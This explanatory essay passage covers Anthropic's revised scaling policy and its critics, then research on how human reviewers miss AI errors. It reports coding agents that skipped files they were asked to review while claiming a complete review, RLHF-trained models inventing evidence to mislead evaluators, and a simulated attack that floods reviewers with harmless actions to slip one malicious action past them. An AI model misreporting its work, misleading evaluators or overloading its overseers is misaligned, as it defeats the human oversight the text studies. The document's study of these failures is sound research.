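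Anthropic also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed the first threshold, and the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI explains that version 3.0 has a single threshold, set at the old second level, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the old first threshold.

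In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to disclose. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, the company has to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments". When the policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism of it as long as they don't reveal its confidential information.

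An appendix on competitors keeps a form of the pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, which could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their standard, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

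The appendix therefore requires no delay when Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of the appendix's scenarios applies.

### The case for visible discretion

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected clear thresholds but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Evidence this uncertain persuaded few people outside the company, and the US government's priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and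 growth.

Some of the later safeguards were also unachievable. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

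The last reason is competition. If a careful company pauses and others do not, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, everyone involved, including overseers, has a motive to conclude that it hasn't. If the declaration leads only to a public report, that motive is weaker and the report may be more honest. This is a serious objection to pre-commitment, because a strict rule can bias the judgement that triggers it, and the bias grows as the penalty becomes clearer and more severe.

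If a company keeps its discretion but discloses its decisions, publicity may not put enough pressure on it. GovAI expects that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause less of a reaction than a broken promise to pause. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It can also change the rules quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

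The later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, on April 2, 2026, stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought it should. Nobody had disputed this, and it doesn't commit the company to anything. The same day, the company reported that it had met two goals on its roadmap, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and it replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. Version 3.2, on April 29, gave real power to somebody other than the executives by letting the trust demand an outside review and requiring its approval of the reviewer. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as the latest.

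### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to the nonprofit's press release, as summarised in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement (AI that does the work of building better AI) but presents it to investors as a core advantage, has dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

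The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI developed as fast as possible. In *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same nonprofit, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week and reported that the share sale raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The sale matters to the argument about commitment because a pause could now cost the company's owners much more.

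Anthropic announced version 3.0 along with a long account of what had gone wrong, so the word "quietly" is unfair. Critics have a better complaint about the years before, when, GovAI finds, many people took the promise to pause as binding despite its escape clause and Anthropic did not correct them. In a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an earlier essay on such commitments, which described companies delaying their models "if needed" without adding that this depended on rivals. The essay also warned that responsible companies might end up following the rules while reckless ones rushed ahead. A participant in another discussion, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but would still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. If companies can drop a promise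 without consequence whenever it turns out to be unwise, everyone will have less reason to trust the next one.

Anthropic's fullest reply to this kind of criticism came in October, a month before the statement, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The complaints included the abandoned commitment to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and reprints the exchange. Amodei conceded that the company had made mistakes but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He then listed choices that had helped safety at a commercial cost, including support for California's AI safety law, strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports another such choice, a four-month delay in releasing the Mythos model.

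These choices are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, although he thinks other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in several cases. But Anthropic chose each sacrifice itself, when it judged that it could afford it. The choices are therefore weaker evidence that it would make a sacrifice it would rather avoid, which is the kind a pre-commitment is meant to secure.

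Amodei also defends a strategy he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. He argues that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is in front, but acknowledges that being in front also speeds up the field. If he is right, a long pause would reduce Anthropic's influence over other companies' safety as well as its revenue. However, the argument gives a company a safety reason to stay ahead no matter how dangerous the race becomes.

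The November essay came with new restraints. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic was delaying training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more for the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest investors thought the delay would ruin the company.

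In the same essay, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise sounds sincere, but its only trigger is the company's own belief, which is subject to the pressures that pre-commitment is meant to guard against.

### Whether Anthropic gave way or corrected a mistake

Anthropic may have dropped a promise under the pressure that the promise was meant to withstand, or it may have corrected a rule that it got wrong in 2023. A company in either position would publish a thoughtful explanation and sincerely believe it, so the quality of the explanation cannot show which of the two happened.

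Timing is more informative, because a company can correct a mistake at any time, while one that gives way to pressure will tend to act when the rule is about to constrain it. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, and this is true of the most demanding security requirements. But the lower threshold for automated research was much closer, and Anthropic removed it two weeks after acknowledging that it was getting harder to rule out having crossed it. Anthropic had also narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it began using it. Both changes are consistent with giving way to pressure, though people also learn most about a rule's faults when they are about to apply it.

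None of Anthropic's stated reasons for the change is that the danger turned out to be smaller. Between 2023 and 2026 it did learn that tests gave less clear answers than it had expected and that some safeguards were not feasible, and these are good grounds for rewriting a rule. The case for correction is weaker when it rests on competition than when it rests on poor tests, because Anthropic had already foreseen in 2023 that one company could not manage the later safeguards alone, and had given itself more room to depart from its commitments for that reason in 2024.

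Outside opinion leans cautiously towards seeing the change as a correction of a faulty rule. GovAI reacted badly at first but became more favourable after closer study, mainly because it prefers an honest account of constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. It had already thought an actual pause unlikely. But it also lists commitments that Anthropic could easily have made and did not, such as minimum spending on its roadmap goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level. A company that only wanted to repair a faulty rule would have had little reason to leave these out. However, the trust's new powers over outside reviews, added in April, suggest that the change was a correction.

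Dated drafts and messages from inside the company could provide better evidence by showing whether staff objected to the old rule on its merits before anyone expected it to stop a model, or only afterwards. Anthropic's future conduct would also be evidence. If a Risk Report finds the danger unacceptably high, or if Anthropic gains the clear lead described in its appendix, slowing down would suggest that it had merely fixed a bad rule, while finding a reason to revise the appendix or deciding that its lead was not clear after all would suggest that it had given in to pressure.

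### Why a lone pause may not hold

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley think it is a mistake to rely this much on a company's good faith. Both were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they left after he returned. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, they argued that self-governance does not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, even in a company whose nonprofit board existed to put its mission first, and they called on governments to regulate. One company's experience cannot prove that every such arrangement will fail, and Toner and McCauley were themselves involved in the dispute they cited. But competition gives a more general reason to expect self-governance to fail.

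Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon call for a slowdown, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. The prisoner's dilemma models situations in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated. The table below applies it to two AI companies, using invented scores where higher is better. Each cell gives Company A's score first, then Company B's.

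| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B can reason the same way. Both continue and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

A law can change the scores, for example by imposing a fine worth 2 points on any company that continues. Continuing would then give A 2 if B pauses and −1 if B doesn't, so A does better by pausing in both cases. An agreement might work without a fine if each company could check immediately whether the other had stopped, and would stop only for as long as the other did. The realistic outcomes would then be that both pause and get 3 each or both continue and get 1 each, so both would choose to pause. Anthropic's appendix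 on competitors offers one side of such an agreement, but no rival has to accept it and Anthropic has no reliable way to check what rivals are doing.

The result depends on the scores. If A's executives believed that continuing could cause a disaster that would ruin A as well, they might pause whatever B did. A short pause is also easier to sustain than a long one, which may help explain why OpenAI could stop training for two weeks in the summer and Anthropic could accept its six-week delay. The table also leaves out any effect on other people. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning and might have spurred governments and rivals to act. The model gives good reason to doubt that one company would sustain a long and expensive pause, but it does not show that pausing alone is always futile.

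The table shows why a self-interested company would continue. Anthropic argues that a company concerned for the world should continue too, because less careful developers would otherwise take over. This argument holds only if the company is right that it is more careful than the others. Every leading developer can believe that about itself, and each has a financial reason to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this point when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

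### Asking governments for the means to slow down

Many employees of AI companies now say they want outside help. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Amodei signed, and according to SmarterX, so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

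The letter asks for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world has to pace it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments must lay this groundwork early because they will not be able to coordinate in a hurry. The table supports his argument, since a conditional agreement works only if each side can verify what the other is doing, and they cannot build the means of verification quickly.

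But the companies gave up little by signing, because the letter obliges no signer to do anything and sets no condition that would trigger action. The belief that no company can stop alone is also convenient for people who would rather not stop, since it lets them treat their own choice as a problem for the government. A better test of the signers' sincerity is whether they support bills that would restrict their own companies.

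In November, Amodei followed with a more specific essay proposing laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and powers to pace development as a whole. Parekh relays a Reuters comparison in which the proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next, while Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much a company thinks it has to reduce its caution when its rivals are free to go faster.

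### Objections to relying on law

A national law does not bind foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Countries face the same problem here as the companies in the table, except that no higher government can fine them.

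Legislation is also slow, and lawmakers give in to pressure too. Anthropic cited government inaction as a reason for changing its policy, and the European Union postponed its own rules on human oversight days before they were due to apply. Legislatures may act too late if they wait for clear evidence, but if they act early they can repeat the mistakes Anthropic made in 2023, and a statute is harder to correct than a company policy.

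Companies also help write the laws that will bind them. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. In Calvin's account, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, as replying that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz objects that a company's draft sets the starting point for negotiation. Toner and McCauley had warned in 2024 that established companies might use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. However, these companies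 know the most about the technology, and lawmakers who refused to hear from them would write worse rules.

Some existing laws are meant to combine legal force with a company's knowledge of its own models. California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. The state thus acts as the outside enforcer that the 2023 policy lacked, although the fine is tiny for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The developer still writes the framework, and so decides what the state can enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin describes as weaker than its scaling policy and without any binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends the separate document on grounds of flexibility.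 To prevent developers from choosing what is enforceable, legislators would have to write the triggers themselves, using the same ambiguous tests that made Anthropic's thresholds hard to apply.

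## How well reviewers catch errors when hurried or overloaded

Safety rules depend on someone checking a model's work for errors. Researchers have measured how often people catch such errors, first in medicine and more recently in programming. In most of these experiments, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, either because they planted the errors or because they have an answer key, and they count how many of the wrong outputs reviewers accept. Reviewers accept many of them, though the counts differ widely from task to task. The experiments also kept each reviewer's time and workload roughly fixed, so they provide limited evidence about the effects of hurry and overload.

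### Wrong advice in medicine

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medical AI is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for every scan and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

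When the AI suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%. The difference between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by wrong ones, because right ones improved accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to hospitals because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

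A later study used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The final test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze settled slightly less often on these scans when they had the tool (0.44 fixations a second against 0.47).

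False alarms did not mislead these readers in the same way. Of the healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. They could look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but where the tool had marked nothing, they had no particular spot to check. AI companies that rely on automated monitors to page their staff face a similar problem, because a responder can investigate a false alert but may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

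Experience seems to help, though the studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings when working alone and 23% when they saw the AI's finding. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the result for very experienced readers differs from that in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where they got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

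Radiologists mostly receive a mark or a number from their software, but a language model also gives reasons, and it writes fluently whether or not it is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

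Other physicians, who did not know which doctors had received faulty advice, scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 85%, and those with some faulty advice averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for the second. The model was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

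The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the trial cannot show how the misled doctors would have done with no advice. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from bad advice, and few of the overseers that Article 14 requires will get that much training.

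Warnings about a particular case may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, which again included deliberate errors in three of six recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

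That is a useful gain, but the doctors may have moved some of their trust from one machine to three others rather than become better judges. If so, the light will help when the models disagree, but when they share a mistake it will show green and do harm.

### Judging answers against the clock

Training a language model on people's approval may also make its mistakes harder to spot, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

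Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading the people who judge its answers. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

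| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings collected for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with general ratings from a public website | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Training had barely made the models more accurate, and the evaluators had not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions with both the untrained and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

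This apparently direct evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' concern has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum post on the same work, they say they do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they question whether this experiment demonstrated it.

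The bugs affect the comparison between the two columns of the table, but they do not explain why the evaluators did so badly in the first column, before the training. On the questions, evaluators had to choose between two answers, and about 41% to 43% of all their judgements on the untrained models were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Time pressure probably explains much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. An evaluator reading 250 words a minute could get through about a fifth of that in three minutes, with no time left to think. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the answer key, so a patient reader could find the answer in the passage. But Wen and colleagues did not give the same evaluators more time on the same passages, so it is unknown how many errors another ten minutes would have prevented.

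### Overseeing a coding agent

An experiment published in October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that people with enough time do much better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, which wrote the code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They moved on when the supplied checks had passed and they were satisfied.

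The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

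Most of them had tried to check, and participants relied on the supplied checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. The problem was the kind of checking they did. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error, because the balance would not be zero.

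Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case to the point where checking failed. In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They missed what the evidence meant in five of those 35, recognised the defect in the other 30, and repaired it in 26 of those. They repaired two more defects by other routes.

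Asking an agent to check its own work is tempting because it takes almost no effort, but the check may be incomplete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either reported a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A user who accepts such a report may mistake the agent's account of its own work for an independent second opinion.

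People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect, so the averages don't show that five more minutes would prevent most failures. Successful participants also spent 62% of the task without touching the keyboard, compared with 43% for the others, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their visible activity could therefore reward the less successful ones.

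Programmers who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about supervisors who fall out of practice.

Most encouragingly, participants improved after feedback. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had done, and in the next three they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may be due to wariness about the experiment, as one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, a reviewer may never learn about a missed defect, or may learn months later when somebody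 else finds it.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people overseeing a good agent may miss more of its silent defects, because it may go hundreds of tasks between obvious failures.

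The 39% average depends on which defects were chosen, so it should not become a rule of thumb. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said the short tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A professional checking code that handles real payments might take more care, but would also have much more to check than the one small function participants were given.

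### What a high approval rate means

Users who approve an agent's actions one at a time may need only seconds to judge each request, but they can face hundreds in a day. A developer can easily measure how often users click "allow", but a rate above 90% doesn't prove approval fatigue, because most requests from a reasonably good agent should be approved.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and three users each answer all 1,000. None of the users refuses a safe request.

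| User | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 9 of 10 | 99.1% |
| Tired and skimming | 3 of 10 | 99.7% |
| Never reads | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The approval rates of a careful user and one who never reads the requests differ by less than one percentage point. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to know which requests were dangerous and check whether each user approved them.

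Approving an agent's action quickly can also be sensible. If a programmer can undo an edit with one command, it may be more efficient to let the agent finish and then inspect the result. Before running their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several described making similar judgments, checking important work closely and approving the rest quickly. One checked the system's actions at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job.

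Others were less comfortable with their habits. One said, "I know it is not good", and blamed a lack of discipline. Another thought that, when busy, they might not notice they had stopped paying attention. A third started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. So a user who approves everything may be choosing to save effort or may have gradually stopped paying attention, and may not know which.

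Even careful people can disagree about what to refuse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) presents 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be difficult. They include installing a package, deploying to a test server and running a deletion command disguised in code. Turan had a language model judge them in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement was built in, because Turan told the model to play characters with different attitudes to risk. But real programmers also differ in this way, so their approval rates reflect their attitudes to risk as well as how much attention they pay.

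If most requests should be approved, software could judge each one and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This approach, called automated approval, spares reviewers the routine clicks that wear them out. But if the software wrongly approves a dangerous action, no person sees it in time to refuse it.

Turan built a program of this kind. It applies fixed rules to clear cases, has a language model score the rest for risk from 0 to 100, and sends a person everything above a chosen score. On the 125 difficult actions, catching every dangerous one required sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too. Ordinary requests would be easier to sort, but the actions that are hardest to sort are likely to include some of those that matter most, and a reviewer will have to judge them.

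### When more review catches less

It may seem safest to have a person check everything. Turan argues that past a certain point this makes a system less safe, because each request uses up attention that a later one will need. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C, and then gets worse with each further review. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

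r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no errors on the first 25 requests. The chance of catching a dangerous request then falls to 60% by the 45th and 20% by the 65th, where it stays. Turan ran the 125 actions through this model and varied how many the program sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent that gave the best result | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer saw everything |
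|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The losses are high throughout because the actions were hard to sort. Turan focuses on the finding that the reviewer did worse at every capacity when asked to review every action.

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter selects 50 for a reviewer, including eight of the dangerous ones. The reviewer catches 90% of those eight, or 7.2 on average. To be more careful, the company then sends the reviewer all 1,000 actions. The reviewer now sees all ten dangerous actions but is exhausted and catches only 30% of them, or three, which is fewer than half as many as before.

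The result depends on the numbers. If f is the share of dangerous actions that the filter passes on, filtering catches more when

f × (catch rate on the short list) > (catch rate on the full list)

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the reviewer could still catch more than 72% of the dangerous actions after reading all 1,000, the company would be right to send everything. Filtering would also be the worse choice if the filter were poor. If it had passed on only three of the ten dangerous actions, the fresh reviewer would have caught 2.7, slightly fewer than the exhausted reviewer did.

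Fatigue alone does not justify showing reviewers fewer actions. In Turan's model, a filter that chose actions at random would never beat full review, because even an exhausted reviewer has a one-in-five chance of catching a dangerous action, and adding a request to the end of the queue does not make the earlier reviews less accurate. Sending fewer actions helps only when the filter removes mostly safe ones, so that the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones while still fresh.

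Real AI systems seem to differ in how well they direct human attention. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. A company choosing between them on accuracy alone could easily miss this difference in staff time.

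A filter may also need to do more than judge each action separately. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through, long before anything visibly went wrong. A person approving that step would have seen little wrong with it. But in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A filter that searched for such evidence could show reviewers something more useful than another ordinary-looking command. A language model read and classified the runs, so these percentages are estimates that people need to check.

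Attackers can also overload reviewers deliberately. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the program sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. With enough of them, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy. The problem is likely to get worse when one person oversees many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the ways such systems can fail.

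Turan acknowledges that none of this measures real fatigue. The shape of the curve is assumed, other researchers had already modelled tiring reviewers, and the conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks especially generous. In the coding experiment, people with a single function to check fixed 39% of silent defects. If the reviewer in the invented example caught 39% of the dangerous actions on the short list instead of 90%, they would catch 3.1 in total, about the same as from reading all 1,000 actions at a 30% catch rate. In that case, the exhausted reviewer would presumably catch less than 30%, but nobody knows how much less.

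### The field data that are missing

These experiments show that people often accept errors, even when they have some time and little to read. But none of them gave comparable reviewers the same material at two speeds or under two workloads. The claim that people accept many more errors when hurried or overloaded rests instead on evaluators who were nearly guessing when given three minutes, on users' self-reports, and on models of fatigue. It is plausible, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to overwhelming.

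Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are likely to be at work. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main mammogram set and in half the cases given to the misled doctors. A reviewer who sees one dangerous action in a thousand has much less reason to stay suspicious. But a professional who knows the system and is accountable for the result may be harder to fool than a volunteer who was told to expect a helpful tool. The rates measured in these experiments could therefore be too low or too high for a given job.

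Companies that sell agents are in the best position to measure how well users catch errors when hurried or overloaded. For each approval request, a company would need to record how long the user looked at it, how many requests the user had already answered that day, and what they decided. Independent experts would then examine a random sample of the approved actions, with as much time as they needed and without knowing how busy the user had been. The sample should include actions that software approved automatically, since otherwise the software's mistakes would go undetected.

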